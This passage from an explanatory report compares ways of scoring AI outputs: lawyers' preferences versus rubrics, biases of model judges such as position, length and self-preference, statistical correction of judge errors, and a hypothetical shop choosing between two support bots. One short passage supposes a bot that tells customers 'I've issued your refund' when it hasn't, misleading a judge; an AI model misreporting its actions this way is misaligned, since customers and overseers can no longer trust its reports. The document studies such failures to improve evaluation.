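Deliberately varying the outputs avoids this difficulty, because the researcher decides in advance which output should be better. But if the change didn't improve the output, a method that detects it is detecting something other than quality.

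### Legal work at three levels of quality

Yang and colleagues varied the outputs in this way for 30 legal tasks, such as revising a contract clause in a client's favour. The tasks and their expert-written rubrics came from Harvey, a legal AI company. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the outputs from a prompt that listed six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance) and set all six to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The researchers kept the differences modest so that the comparisons wouldn't be too easy.

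The raters were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received three outputs, one at each level, and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, with no ties allowed. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task and produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

| Result | Preferences | Rubrics | Expected by chance |
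|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate (share of single comparisons that match the intended order) | 66.9% | 54.2% | 50% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgements | 0.908 | 0.150 | 0 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes | |

The rubric win rate compares the two outputs' total scores and counts a tie as half a win. The 95% interval for the difference in win rates is 6.7 to 18.6 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

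The time saved by pairwise comparison depends on the number of outputs. Three outputs need either three rubric scores or three comparisons. Ten outputs need either ten rubric scores, which would take about 47 minutes at the median speed, or 45 comparisons to cover every pair, which would take about 86 minutes. An evaluator can save time by comparing only some of the pairs. The rubric times exclude the work of writing the rubrics, which can be considerable.

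### Why pooling widens the gap

The gap in win rate (66.9% to 54.2%) looks much smaller than the gap in rank correlation (0.908 to 0.150), though both come from the same judgements. The win rate is the average accuracy of single comparisons. For the rank correlation, Yang and colleagues first combined all the lawyers' judgements on a task, using average scores for rubrics and Bradley–Terry ratings for preferences.

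Combining many judgements makes a small advantage much easier to detect. Each pair of quality levels on each task received about 17 votes. If each vote independently has a 66.9% chance of favouring the better output, the majority will favour it about 93% of the time. If the chance is 54.2%, the majority will favour it only about 64% of the time. The actual results were close to these figures. Pooled preferences put 91% of pairs in the intended order, and pooled rubric scores did so for 57%.

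The correlation exaggerates the difference further because there are only three levels to rank. Swapping two neighbouring levels lowers a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5, and reversing all three lowers it to −1.

Pooling reviewers' scores removes only random errors. If a rubric has no criterion that covers the difference between two memos, lawyers using it will miss that difference no matter how many of them score the memos.

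The 0.908 therefore applies when an evaluator can collect many votes on each task. A single lawyer comparing one pair of memos will agree with the intended order only 66.9% of the time.

### How much of the advantage came from length

The "excellent" outputs were the longest, and in 99.3% of comparisons the output from the higher level was longer. A program that always chose the longer output would therefore have easily outperformed the lawyers, so a high win rate on this test is weak evidence of good legal judgement.

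To measure the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers redo 300 comparisons. Claude rewrote only the weaker output in each pair, making it longer than the "excellent" one by about as much as it had been shorter. The share of choices for the "excellent" output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

Let L be the percentage points that the "excellent" output gains from being longer, and Q what it gains from everything else. Yang and colleagues assume that being shorter costs it the same L points and that Q stays the same. Then

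50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 13.3, so Q = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. This estimate is rough because there were only 12 lawyers, and its 95% interval is about 44% to 94%.

The assumption may well be wrong. A model that has to write a longer memo may add useful analysis as well as padding, which would improve the weaker output and reduce Q. Some of the 66% could then be a reasonable response to better content. The test shows that the lawyers' choices depended heavily on which memo was longer, but it doesn't show that those choices were mistaken.

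Under the same model, the win rate would be 57% if length were balanced, with an interval from about 51% to 63%. The rubrics' 54% is within that range, even though the longer output was nearly always the intended winner for them too. So it is unclear whether preferences would still have beaten the rubrics with outputs of equal length.

Lawyers with at least 20 years of practice chose the higher-level output only 56% of the time, compared with 74% for those with four to seven years, which is another reason to doubt the intended order. The senior group had only seven members, so the difference could be due to chance. These lawyers may also have valued something the prompt didn't ask for, such as brevity.

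### What the rubrics could detect

The immediate cause of the rubrics' poor result is that their criteria rarely gave the higher-level output more points. Yang and colleagues compared outputs from different levels on each criterion that awards points, and about three-quarters of these comparisons were ties. When the scores differed, the higher-level output scored higher only slightly more often than it scored lower. For "excellent" against "good", it received more points in 13.3% of comparisons and fewer in 11.1%.

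Equal scores aren't necessarily a mistake. One task is to identify the form a company should file for a contested proxy statement, and its rubric has only two criteria. If all three outputs name the right form and explain it adequately, they should get the same marks, even if one is more nuanced. The prompt varied broad qualities, while Harvey's lawyers had written the rubrics earlier to check each task's specific requirements.

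Of the 84 items in five rubrics that the researchers examined, 67 did concern at least one of the six qualities, but mostly completeness. An output could therefore improve in judgement or nuance without earning many more points. Removing penalties barely improved the ranking that the lawyers' scores produced, so penalties weren't the main problem.

The experiment is good evidence that preferences detected these particular differences better than the rubrics tested did. Lawyers might still be able to write a rubric that does as well. A fairer test of rubrics in general would include some written to distinguish deep analysis from shallow and careful reasoning from careless.

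### When the outputs are equally good

A method that is good at finding differences may also pick up differences that don't matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), using pairs of responses that a program had confirmed followed the same formatting instructions equally well. One response in each pair also had an irrelevant feature, such as a more assertive tone. Four open models, now old, were told to consider only the formatting when judging the responses.

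When the judges scored the two responses separately on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the model. When they compared the responses directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the researchers allowed ties.

On ordinary chat questions, the researchers rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewrites reversed about 35% of the pairwise choices but only 9% of the rankings implied by scoring each answer separately. Some rewrites may have improved the answer, so the result on equally good responses is stronger evidence.

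These percentages come from model judges giving a single overall mark, so they don't carry over to lawyers using rubrics, but they are consistent with the effect of length in JudgmentBench. Putting two outputs side by side draws attention to small differences, which improves the judgment if those differences reflect quality and worsens it otherwise.

### One judge model, two rankings

The benchmark *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) shows how much a ranking can change with the evaluation method. Models received the facts of 988 cases, such as an industrial accident or a server failure, with the conclusions removed, and had to propose hypotheses worth investigating. Fifteen models each did this twice, once directly and once with a set of analytical techniques. Those 30 sets of hypotheses and a reference set made 31 entries.

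Zhong and colleagues used one judge model, seed-2.0-pro, for both pairwise voting and rubric scoring on the same six qualities. When they switched from votes to rubric scores, 28 of the 31 entries changed rank, and the reference moved from eighth to first.

Most entries, however, moved only a few places between the two rankings. The average change was 3.4 places, and the published ranks have a correlation of 0.89. Many rubric scores were nearly identical. All 31 entries averaged between 4.00 and 4.85 on the five-point scale, and those in second, third and fourth place all averaged 4.73. With gaps this small, a slight change in marking can reorder several entries.

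Zhong and colleagues argue that votes separate the models better than rubric scores do. Their stronger evidence is that at least 95% of rubric scores in the scientific fields were 4 or higher, which left the judge little room to mark one good answer above another. They also argue that the ratings from votes spread over hundreds of points while the rubric scores stay within one point. That comparison is meaningless because the units differ, and multiplying every rubric score by 400 would spread those out too.

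People wrote the original papers and investigation reports, but GPT-5.4 extracted the reference hypotheses from them with access to the conclusions, so the reference's rise does not show that human work won. A checking step sent back any hypothesis that lacked adequate support, and the rubric also rewards well-supported hypotheses. That may partly explain the reference's high score, though nobody has tested it. The reference had the highest rubric score in finance, IT operations and accident investigation, but in none of the three scientific fields.

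The judge's instructions may explain some of the other changes. For the votes, Zhong and colleagues told the judge that an output's weakest hypothesis matters as much as its strongest. The rubric score averages over all the hypotheses, so one bad hypothesis among several good ones counts against an output less than it does in the votes.

Experts also voted on 1,500 pairs, and their overall ranking of the models correlated at 0.98 with the judge's. This supports using the judge as a substitute for expert voters, at least for ranking models. It doesn't show that votes are better than rubrics, because the experts didn't give rubric scores. Using their votes to choose between the methods would repeat the original problem of using one method to evaluate the other.

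### What each method is better at showing

Preferences are better than rubrics at showing which outputs people would choose overall, including when the differences are small or hard to put into words. They are most useful for ranking whole systems, where an evaluator can pool many votes. They don't show whether any output is good enough.

Rubrics are better than preferences at showing whether an output meets a particular requirement, and so what to fix. That information is hard to recover from preferences afterwards. In Hwang and colleagues' study, a judge model scored how fully each report covered the expected content. Those scores matched experts' overall preferences on only 25% of 60 pairs, but matched the experts' own marks for coverage on 58%. One expert's preferences mostly followed their own marks for relevance and coverage, while another expert gave more weight to whether citations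 supported the claims.

An evaluator can collect rubric scores and preference votes on the same outputs. In the painting study, the experts' choices determined the order of the paintings, and the paintings whose ratings they agreed on were used to set the 1-to-5 scale. If votes and rubric scores conflict, the evaluator should first look at the individual criteria. Ties on most criteria suggest that the rubric doesn't cover what the voters noticed. Repeating some votes with outputs of equal length would then help show whether the voters were responding only to length.

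## Model-based judging: a substitute rater

A judge model can stand in for a person who picks the better of two outputs, checks one output against a rubric or decides whether an answer is right. The judge's instructions determine which of these it does, so readers who know only that a model judged the outputs can't tell what was measured.

The wording of those instructions can change what is measured, even when the name stays the same. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) compares how researchers asked for ratings of "fluency" on SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings. The human raters considered whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. They assessed five summaries together, using a scale from 1 to 5. One judge prompt used a scale from 1 to 3 and added spelling, punctuation and word choice. Another gave no definition and asked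 which summary was more fluent "relative to the passage". That wording can lead the judge to compare the summary with its source, which has little to do with how well the sentences read.

The prompt that Pombal and colleagues used for HealthBench contains a rule with a similar effect. When a criterion lists examples after "for example" or "including", the answer doesn't have to mention all of them. Deleting that rule would make the test stricter without changing any criteria, so anyone who publishes a judge's scores should publish the full prompt too.

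### What goes in and what comes out

| The judge's job | It receives | It returns | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a winner | The task and two outputs | "A", "B" or "tie" | The order of the outputs can change the verdict |
| Give a mark | The task, one output and a scale | A number | Judges use the same scale differently |
| Check criteria | One output, with one criterion or a whole list | "Met" or "not met" for each criterion | It ignores anything the rubric leaves out |
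| Assess correctness unaided | A question and an output, but no reference answer | "Right" or "wrong" | The judge may be unable to solve the problem |

An evaluator can use the same criteria for the first three jobs, as Pombal and colleagues did with instructions such as "no commas", but only the judge that checks criteria shows which instruction a model broke.

Judging correctness without a reference answer is usually harder than answer matching, where the judge sees one, but the best judges have become good at it. JudgeBench contains 350 pairs of answers, each labelled to show which answer is correct. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that the best of 21 judges agreed with those labels 96% of the time and the weakest 65%. Guessing would get about half right.

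### Agreement with people

Much of today's practice goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which compared model judges with people on a set of open-ended questions called MT-Bench. OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time, according to *Testing the Testers* (2025). The 2023 paper also described three biases that researchers still test for. A judge may prefer an answer because of its position, because it is longer, or because the judge wrote it, though the data were too limited to show whether the third bias existed.

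Norman and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in March and April 2026. Their 21 judges came from nine companies and made about 541,000 judgments on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, a set of pairs in which one answer is labelled better. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, about as often as people had agreed with each other in 2023.

Norman and colleagues give more weight to Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. On MT-Bench, kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51, which is 34 to 41 points below raw agreement. They conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate.

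About half of that gap has nothing to do with chance. The raw agreement figures leave out every comparison that a person called a tie, but kappa appears to include them, because the paper describes three balanced labels (A, B and tie) with chance agreement of about one-third. For the judge with the highest kappa, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, raw agreement was 0.849 and kappa was 0.511. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives its agreement over all comparisons:

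pₒ = pₑ + κ(1 − pₑ) = 1/3 + 0.511 × 2/3 ≈ 0.67.

Gemini therefore agreed with people on about 67% of all comparisons, and on 85% of those without a tie. Including ties accounts for about 17 points of its 34-point gap, and correcting for chance accounts for the other 16 or so. The same calculation splits the gap roughly in half for every judge in the audit.

If the agreement rate and kappa had both excluded ties, and the two remaining labels had been equally common, Gemini's kappa would have been about (0.849 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.70, which is 15 points below its agreement rate. On RewardBench, which has no ties among its labels, the gap averaged 10 points.

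Whether ties should count depends on what the judge is for. A judge that picks a winner where people see a tie does little harm to a ranking of models over thousands of comparisons, but it is a poor tool for deciding whether a new version is noticeably better. A kappa of 0.5 doesn't show that judges are worse than people, because people's agreement with each other would also fall if ties counted.

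A judge's rank on one benchmark was a poor guide to its rank on another. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. This drop of 15 places was the largest change, as the results section and published kappas show, although the paper's abstract gives 14. Some of the changes mean little, because neighbouring judges' MT-Bench kappas differed by less than a point on average. Llama's drop is too large to dismiss for that reason. It agreed with 66% of JudgeBench's labels, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 96%. MT-Bench records which answer people prefer and JudgeBench records which is correct, so a judge can predict preferences fairly well and still be bad at identifying correct answers.

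### Position and repeatability

To measure position bias, Norman and colleagues showed each pair of MT-Bench answers in both orders. A judge with no position bias and no ties would choose the first answer half the time, so they measured how far the actual share was from 0.5. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. The measure doesn't show direction, so Qwen could have chosen the first answer either 69% or 31% of the time. If an evaluator always showed the same one of two equally good models first, a judge that chose the first answer 69% of the time would give that model a lead of about 140 points on Arena's scale.

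Newer and larger models usually had less position bias, but there were exceptions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, both among the newer judges, scored 0.083 and 0.094.

A judge can have a low average bias score and still change many verdicts when the answers swap places, because shifts towards the first answer cancel shifts towards the second. MiniMax M2.7 scored 0.020, yet 18.1% of its verdicts changed, almost as many as Qwen's 18.9%. Some of those changes were probably random, since MiniMax was also the least repeatable judge. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, fewer than 4% of verdicts changed. Evaluators should therefore report both the average bias and the share of changed verdicts.

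Running a judge several times does not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the audit, with a reliability of 0.992 over repeated runs, and also the most biased. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. This combination, which Norman and colleagues call a paradox, is to be expected because they set every judge's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. A judge that favoured one position in the first run would nearly always do so again.

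Repeatable marks can also be wrong in other ways. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small, older models mark 300 responses three times each, on a scale up to 100. The models gave identical marks all three times for 97% and 92% of the responses. But their marks correlated only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average marks of nine people, who agreed closely with each other. The models were also too generous, by an average of 23 and 10 points. The responses came from GPT-2, a very weak model, so these figures are weak evidence about current judges and outputs.

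The usual remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders. Pombal and colleagues recorded a tie if the two runs picked different winners, and a win if one run picked a winner and the other was a tie. This prevents either model from gaining an advantage through its position, but it leaves many pairs undecided if the judge's verdict often changes with the order.

### Length

All 21 judges in the audit scored very low on verbosity bias, which Norman and colleagues measured as the correlation between the difference in the answers' lengths and the verdict. The highest score was 0.0103. They warn that this result comes from a single prompt and a single measure.

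Longer answers are often better because they cover more, so even a fair judge's verdicts would normally correlate somewhat with length. A correlation of almost exactly zero for every judge is therefore hard to interpret, and it doesn't show that the judges would ignore padding.

A more direct test makes an answer longer without improving it. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) added a generic, harmless passage to answers from LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead judges. Their measure of verbosity bias fell from 0.547 for the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, to about 0.13 for MiniMax's much stronger models. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that can also read images, using wordier versions of answers with the same meaning. Extra words affected these judges even more than a change in order did. Stronger judges seem less easily swayed by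 length, but an evaluator should still test a judge with padded answers.

### Favouring their own outputs

A judge that ranks its own outputs first isn't necessarily biased, because those outputs may be the best. Pombal and colleagues avoided this problem by looking only at failures. They took criteria that a program can check, found the ones that each output failed, and counted how often a judge wrongly marked them as met. Their measure of self-preference is

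(share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes).

A judge that passes 15% of its own failed outputs and 10% of those from unrelated models has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient with both. Models from the judge's family don't count as unrelated, since the judge might favour them too.

The April 2026 study tested 12 judges on two kinds of checkable criteria. For the simple instructions, most ratios were slightly above 1, but few of the differences were statistically significant. For programming problems, the judge read the code and predicted whether it would pass each test. Eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1, including 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. Precise criteria are therefore not enough to prevent self-preference.

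GPT-5's ratio overstates the effect it would have on most scores. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so it rarely passed other models' failures. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own also has a ratio of 20.

Favouritism is not the only possible cause, since a strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot. To account for this, Pombal and colleagues compared outputs that were about equally hard to judge. GPT-5's ratio then ranged from 7 to 15 in three of the four groups and was zero in the easiest. This comparison can't rule out that a judge misreads a problem in the same way when it writes an answer and when it marks one.

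Another test suggests that recognition is part of the cause. Nine of the judges also guessed which outputs were their own. On code, their ratio was 1.88 for outputs they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. Whatever the cause, a model that makes errors that the judge misses gets a higher score than it deserves.

Self-preference was strongest in pairwise comparisons, probably because the judge sees its own output beside another model's. It was much weaker when judges checked criteria or gave an overall mark, with little difference between the two. This comparison of formats used only open models, because running the commercial ones in every format would have cost too much.

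No program can determine the right verdicts for HealthBench, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges from different model families. They also subtracted each judge's average leniency. According to the abstract, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points out of 100, though the largest figure in the results is 10.9, for the very small Gemma 3 4B scoring itself. GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 extra points, which could easily decide a ranking of leading models. Two Llama judges judged their own failures more strictly than those of other models.

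The choice of judge can affect scores even without self-preference. Gemma 3 4B marked GPT-5 down by 12.5 points, more than it marked itself up.

Panels of judges help only partly. On code, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's outputs from 20 to 4, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.8 to 1.3. On the simple instructions, the panel made no significant difference.

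The main limit is that judges make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they always make the same errors. Yang, Hou and Yang asked the same small judge for one, three and five verdicts on each pair, and its accuracy rose only from 46% to 48%. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

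More reasoning did not reduce self-preference either. At high effort, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the simple instructions more accurately, but its self-preference ratio rose from about 1.0 to 1.6. Both estimates are uncertain. A simple precaution is to choose a judge from a model family that is not in the comparison.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs can correct its scores. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable outputs that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of unacceptable outputs that it rejects. In these terms, the formula for how scorer errors affect a reported score becomes

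observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models.

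Suppose a judge accepts 62% of one model's outputs and 66% of another's. Its sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.8 for the first and 0.7 for the second, perhaps because the second model is also the judge.

| | Observed rate | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.62 | 0.8 | 0.42 / 0.7 = 0.60 |
| Second model | 0.66 | 0.7 | 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.60 |

The two models are equally good, and the four-point lead comes entirely from the judge's errors.

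Judge errors also make real differences look smaller. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a model that is right 50% of the time scores 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%, so a 40-point difference shrinks to 24 points. This judge overrates any model with a true rate below 75% and underrates any model above it.

Estimating the error rates requires outputs that people have labelled, known as a calibration set. Suppose the true rate is 60% and people have labelled 200 outputs chosen at random. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the following margins, even if the judge marks an unlimited number of other outputs.

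| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| The 200 human labels alone, without a judge | about 7 points |
| Judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, corrected | about 9 points |
| Judge with sensitivity and specificity both 0.95, corrected | about 3 points |

With the weaker judge, the evaluator would do better to report only the human labels. Lee and colleagues reduce the margin by first labelling about ten outputs of each kind, then labelling more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that one calibration set can serve several models if the judge makes errors at the same rates on all of them, which is risky to assume because of self-preference.

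Small calibration sets can make corrected rates imprecise or even impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labelled examples of one kind for a set of film recommendations, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) concludes that 48 labelled outputs per condition were too few for a precise corrected figure.

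Rare properties are especially difficult to measure with a model judge. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 61/70 (0.871) and its specificity was 91/94 (0.968). If it had called 5% of new pairs similar, the rate corrected for these errors would have been about 2%. Three more false positives among the 94 dissimilar pairs would have made that estimate negative. The researchers allowed for this uncertainty by recalculating their results 10,000 times with resampled papers and error rates.

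The calibration set doesn't need the same share of acceptable outputs as the test set, but the judge must have the same sensitivity and specificity on both. These can change a lot when the outputs come from a different source. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four judges a reference solution and a marking scheme for high-school maths problems. Gemini 3 Pro gave the same mark as the experts on 68% of solutions written by models but only 38% of those written by real students, and no other judge did better on the students' work. A second human marker matched the experts' marks on 82% of a sample of 50.

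Mao and colleagues think the students' mistakes were more varied and less familiar to the judges. Where Gemini disagreed most with the experts, it often gave partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. A school that tested such a judge only on model-written solutions would greatly overestimate how well the judge marks students' work.

### When people legitimately disagree

The correction assumes that each output is either acceptable or unacceptable. Lee and colleagues say so, and assume that human raters agree or that some rule has settled their disagreements. But two careful people can disagree about whether a comment is toxic, and one person can find both answers reasonable.

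Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, explain how making people choose one answer hides the fact that some would accept more than one. Suppose 30% of people think a comment can only be called toxic, 30% think it can only be called not toxic, and 40% would accept either answer. If everyone in the last group picks "not toxic" when they have to choose, the data will show that 30% of people consider the comment toxic. If people could tick every answer they found reasonable, 70% would tick "toxic".

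Suppose a model's judgments over repeated runs have the same mix as people's, but it picks "toxic" whenever it rates both answers acceptable. It will label the comment toxic in 70% of runs and appear to disagree strongly with people, although it differs from them only in how it chooses between two acceptable answers. A model with a quite different mix of judgments could match people's forced choices better.

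Which figure to use depends on what the ratings will be used to decide. A website that hides comments when at least half of its readers could reasonably call them toxic should use the 70% figure, and would hide this comment. If it used the forced choices, it would leave the comment up.

The published version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. In the worst case, judges chosen for their agreement with people who had to pick one answer performed 31% worse than judges chosen using all the answers that people found reasonable.

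A case study in the earlier version shows why evaluators need to ask people for all the answers they find reasonable. Its data on toxic comments contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people who hadn't chosen "toxic" would also have accepted it, and no measure of agreement can make up for not knowing which assumption is right. When they assumed this never happened, the judge chosen by standard agreement made the same decisions as people on 61% of comments, and the judge chosen by their alternative measure did so on only 6%. When they assumed it happened 40% of the time, the figures were 42% for standard agreement and 96% for the alternative.

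Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting people choose more than one answer, or adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions to use it when both answers are reasonable. The evaluator can then compare the share of people who accept each answer with how often the judge accepts it across repeated runs, instead of reducing people's ratings to a majority vote. In their simulations, collecting three ratings per item instead of one helped more than any other change they tried. With one rating per item, the resulting decision differed from the whole population's on 30% of items.

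If the disagreement is between groups, such as patients and doctors, an evaluator should report the judge's agreement with each group separately, because an average over both might not describe its agreement with either.

### Should judges stand in for people?

Model judges are fast and cheap enough to mark outputs that would be too expensive to have people read, and their marks can be accurate enough to be useful. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, using rubrics taken from published papers. A copy of the original model marked the plans using the rubrics, which the model in training couldn't see. Machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans, and preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of research goals.

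That result is better evidence than a rise in the judge's own scores, because people made the final comparison. Unlike in the cases described earlier, rubric training didn't make the answers worse. Goel and colleagues noticed that training made the plans much longer and limited their length, which may have helped prevent this. Their judge was good enough to improve the average plan, but that doesn't show that its mark for any single plan was reliable.

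Chehbouni and colleagues argue that the evidence doesn't yet justify the enthusiasm for model judges. Researchers usually validate a judge by showing that its marks correlate with human ratings, but those ratings may rest on vague criteria and instructions that raters understood differently. High agreement with poor ratings shows only that the judge reproduces them. This objection matters most for properties such as fluency and helpfulness. A judge of code can instead be validated against test results, which don't depend on raters' opinions.

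Yang, Hou and Yang point out that replacing the judge can change a score even if the outputs stay the same, and a newer version isn't always better. In their tests, one MiniMax release was not significantly more accurate than the release before it, and no judge was best on all four datasets. Norman and colleagues note that companies can also update a model without telling its users. An evaluator who tracks progress should therefore keep some old outputs and have the judge mark them again in each round.

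The most serious objection is that judges tend to be wrong about the same outputs. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three low-cost language models from different companies and two "decision models", which return probabilities instead of text. The language models cost at least 16 times as much to run, but were significantly more accurate than either decision model in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

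On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. When Jev, one of the decision models, was most confident but wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about half the time if the errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies made the same errors.

Some of these "errors" may occur because the judges and the human raters were measuring different things. On the graded datasets, the judges used rubrics that Rao and Callison-Burch had written, while the human raters had followed each dataset's original instructions and perhaps some unwritten conventions. Most of the judges gave lower marks than people did, which fits this explanation. But an evaluator who wants to know what the original raters would say still gets the wrong answer, and using more judges won't reveal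 the error.

Shared errors also affect which outputs an evaluator should send to people when human labels are limited. A random sample that includes outputs on which the judges agree can find cases where all the judges give the same wrong judgment. Sending only the outputs on which they disagree misses every such case.

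## Matching a scoring method to a claim

Suppose a shop has to choose between two customer-support systems, A and B, and scores both with all five methods. Suppose also that the samples are large enough that chance doesn't explain any of the differences.

| Method | What the shop did | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Asked policy questions with one short answer, such as how many days customers have to return shoes | 94% | 82% |
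| Pass rate | Ran 1,000 test refunds and had a program check the order database afterwards | 52% | 60% |
| Preference | Showed customers both systems' replies to their question and asked which they preferred | 40% | 60% |
| Rubric | Had support experts mark replies against a weighted list of criteria | 66% | 60% |
| Judge model | Had a model read each conversation and decide whether the customer's problem was resolved | 80% | 78% |

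A wins on three scores and B on two. The results don't contradict each other, because each supports a different claim.

| Method | Claim the score supports | Tempting claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | A gives the stored answer to more of these policy questions | A gives customers better advice about policy |
| Pass rate | B leaves the database in the right state after more of these test refunds | B will handle 60% of real refund requests correctly |
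| Preference | Customers choose B's reply over A's more often | Customers are satisfied with B |
| Rubric | A's replies earn more of the points that the experts assigned | A's replies are good enough to send |
| Judge model | The judge accepts slightly more of A's conversations as resolved | A resolves more customers' problems |

Real customers usually describe a situation rather than ask how many days they have to return shoes. The policy questions don't test whether the system can work out which rule applies to that situation. Real refund requests may be easier or harder than the test refunds. The system can also issue a correct refund with a rude reply, much as code that passed its tests often wasn't good enough for METR's maintainers to merge.

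Customers may choose B's reply because it is the less bad of two poor ones, or they may choose it even though it is wrong. Thomas and colleagues point out that people can be satisfied with incorrect answers and dissatisfied with correct ones. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew had done well with the users who tried it.

The judge is given only the conversation, so it can't verify that a refund went through. If A tends to write "I've issued your refund" when it hasn't, the judge will count those conversations as resolved. That could explain why A scores higher with the judge while completing fewer refunds. The shop can check the database to see whether refunds were issued in the conversations that the judge counted as resolved.

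The conflict between the rubric and the customers is harder to interpret. Customers may value something that the experts left out, as the lawyers in JudgmentBench seemed to, or they may overlook mistakes that the experts noticed. Reading the replies where the two methods disagree should show which explanation is more common.

### Why the scores can't be converted into one another

System B scores 60% on three of the methods, but the three figures have nothing in common except the number.

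- The 60% win rate depends on the opponent. Suppose customers prefer A to the shop's old chatbot 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. B's odds against A are 1.5 to 1, so under the Bradley–Terry model its odds against the old chatbot are 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1, a win rate of 86%.
- The 60% pass rate depends on the tests. If 400 of the 1,000 test refunds were partial refunds and B passed only 120 of those, dropping them would raise its pass rate to 480/600, or 80%.
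- The 60% rubric score depends on the weights. If 20 of the 100 available points are for quoting the policy word for word, which B never does, removing that criterion would raise its score to 60/80, or 75%.

B is the same system throughout, but no fixed formula can convert its pass rate into a win rate. The pass rate is based on the state of a database and the win rate on customers' choices, whereas Celsius converts to Fahrenheit because both scales measure temperature. A formula relating B's two rates would have to change whenever someone changed the tests or the opponent.

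Averaging the five scores raises the same problem. With equal weights, A averages 66.4% and B averages 68.0%, so B wins. If the shop had compared the systems with the old chatbot instead of with each other, their preference scores would have been 80% and 86%. A would then average 74.4% and B about 73.1%, so A would win, although neither the systems nor the customers' tastes had changed. The gap in preference scores is 20 points when the systems are compared head-to-head and 6 points when they are compared with the old chatbot, so the choice of opponent determines how much customers' preferences count in the average.

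Equal weights are also a value judgement. They count one more correct refund in every 100 the same as one more customer in every 100 choosing the reply. A shop might reasonably think a failed refund is much worse than a slightly less pleasant reply, but the average doesn't show that anyone chose the weights.

The shop would do better to make the judgement openly. It could require a 95% pass rate before any system issues refunds. Neither A nor B would qualify, so staff would keep issuing refunds and the shop would choose a system only for answering questions. It could then require a minimum accuracy on policy facts and use customer preference to choose among the systems that meet it. If the minimum were 90%, only A would qualify.

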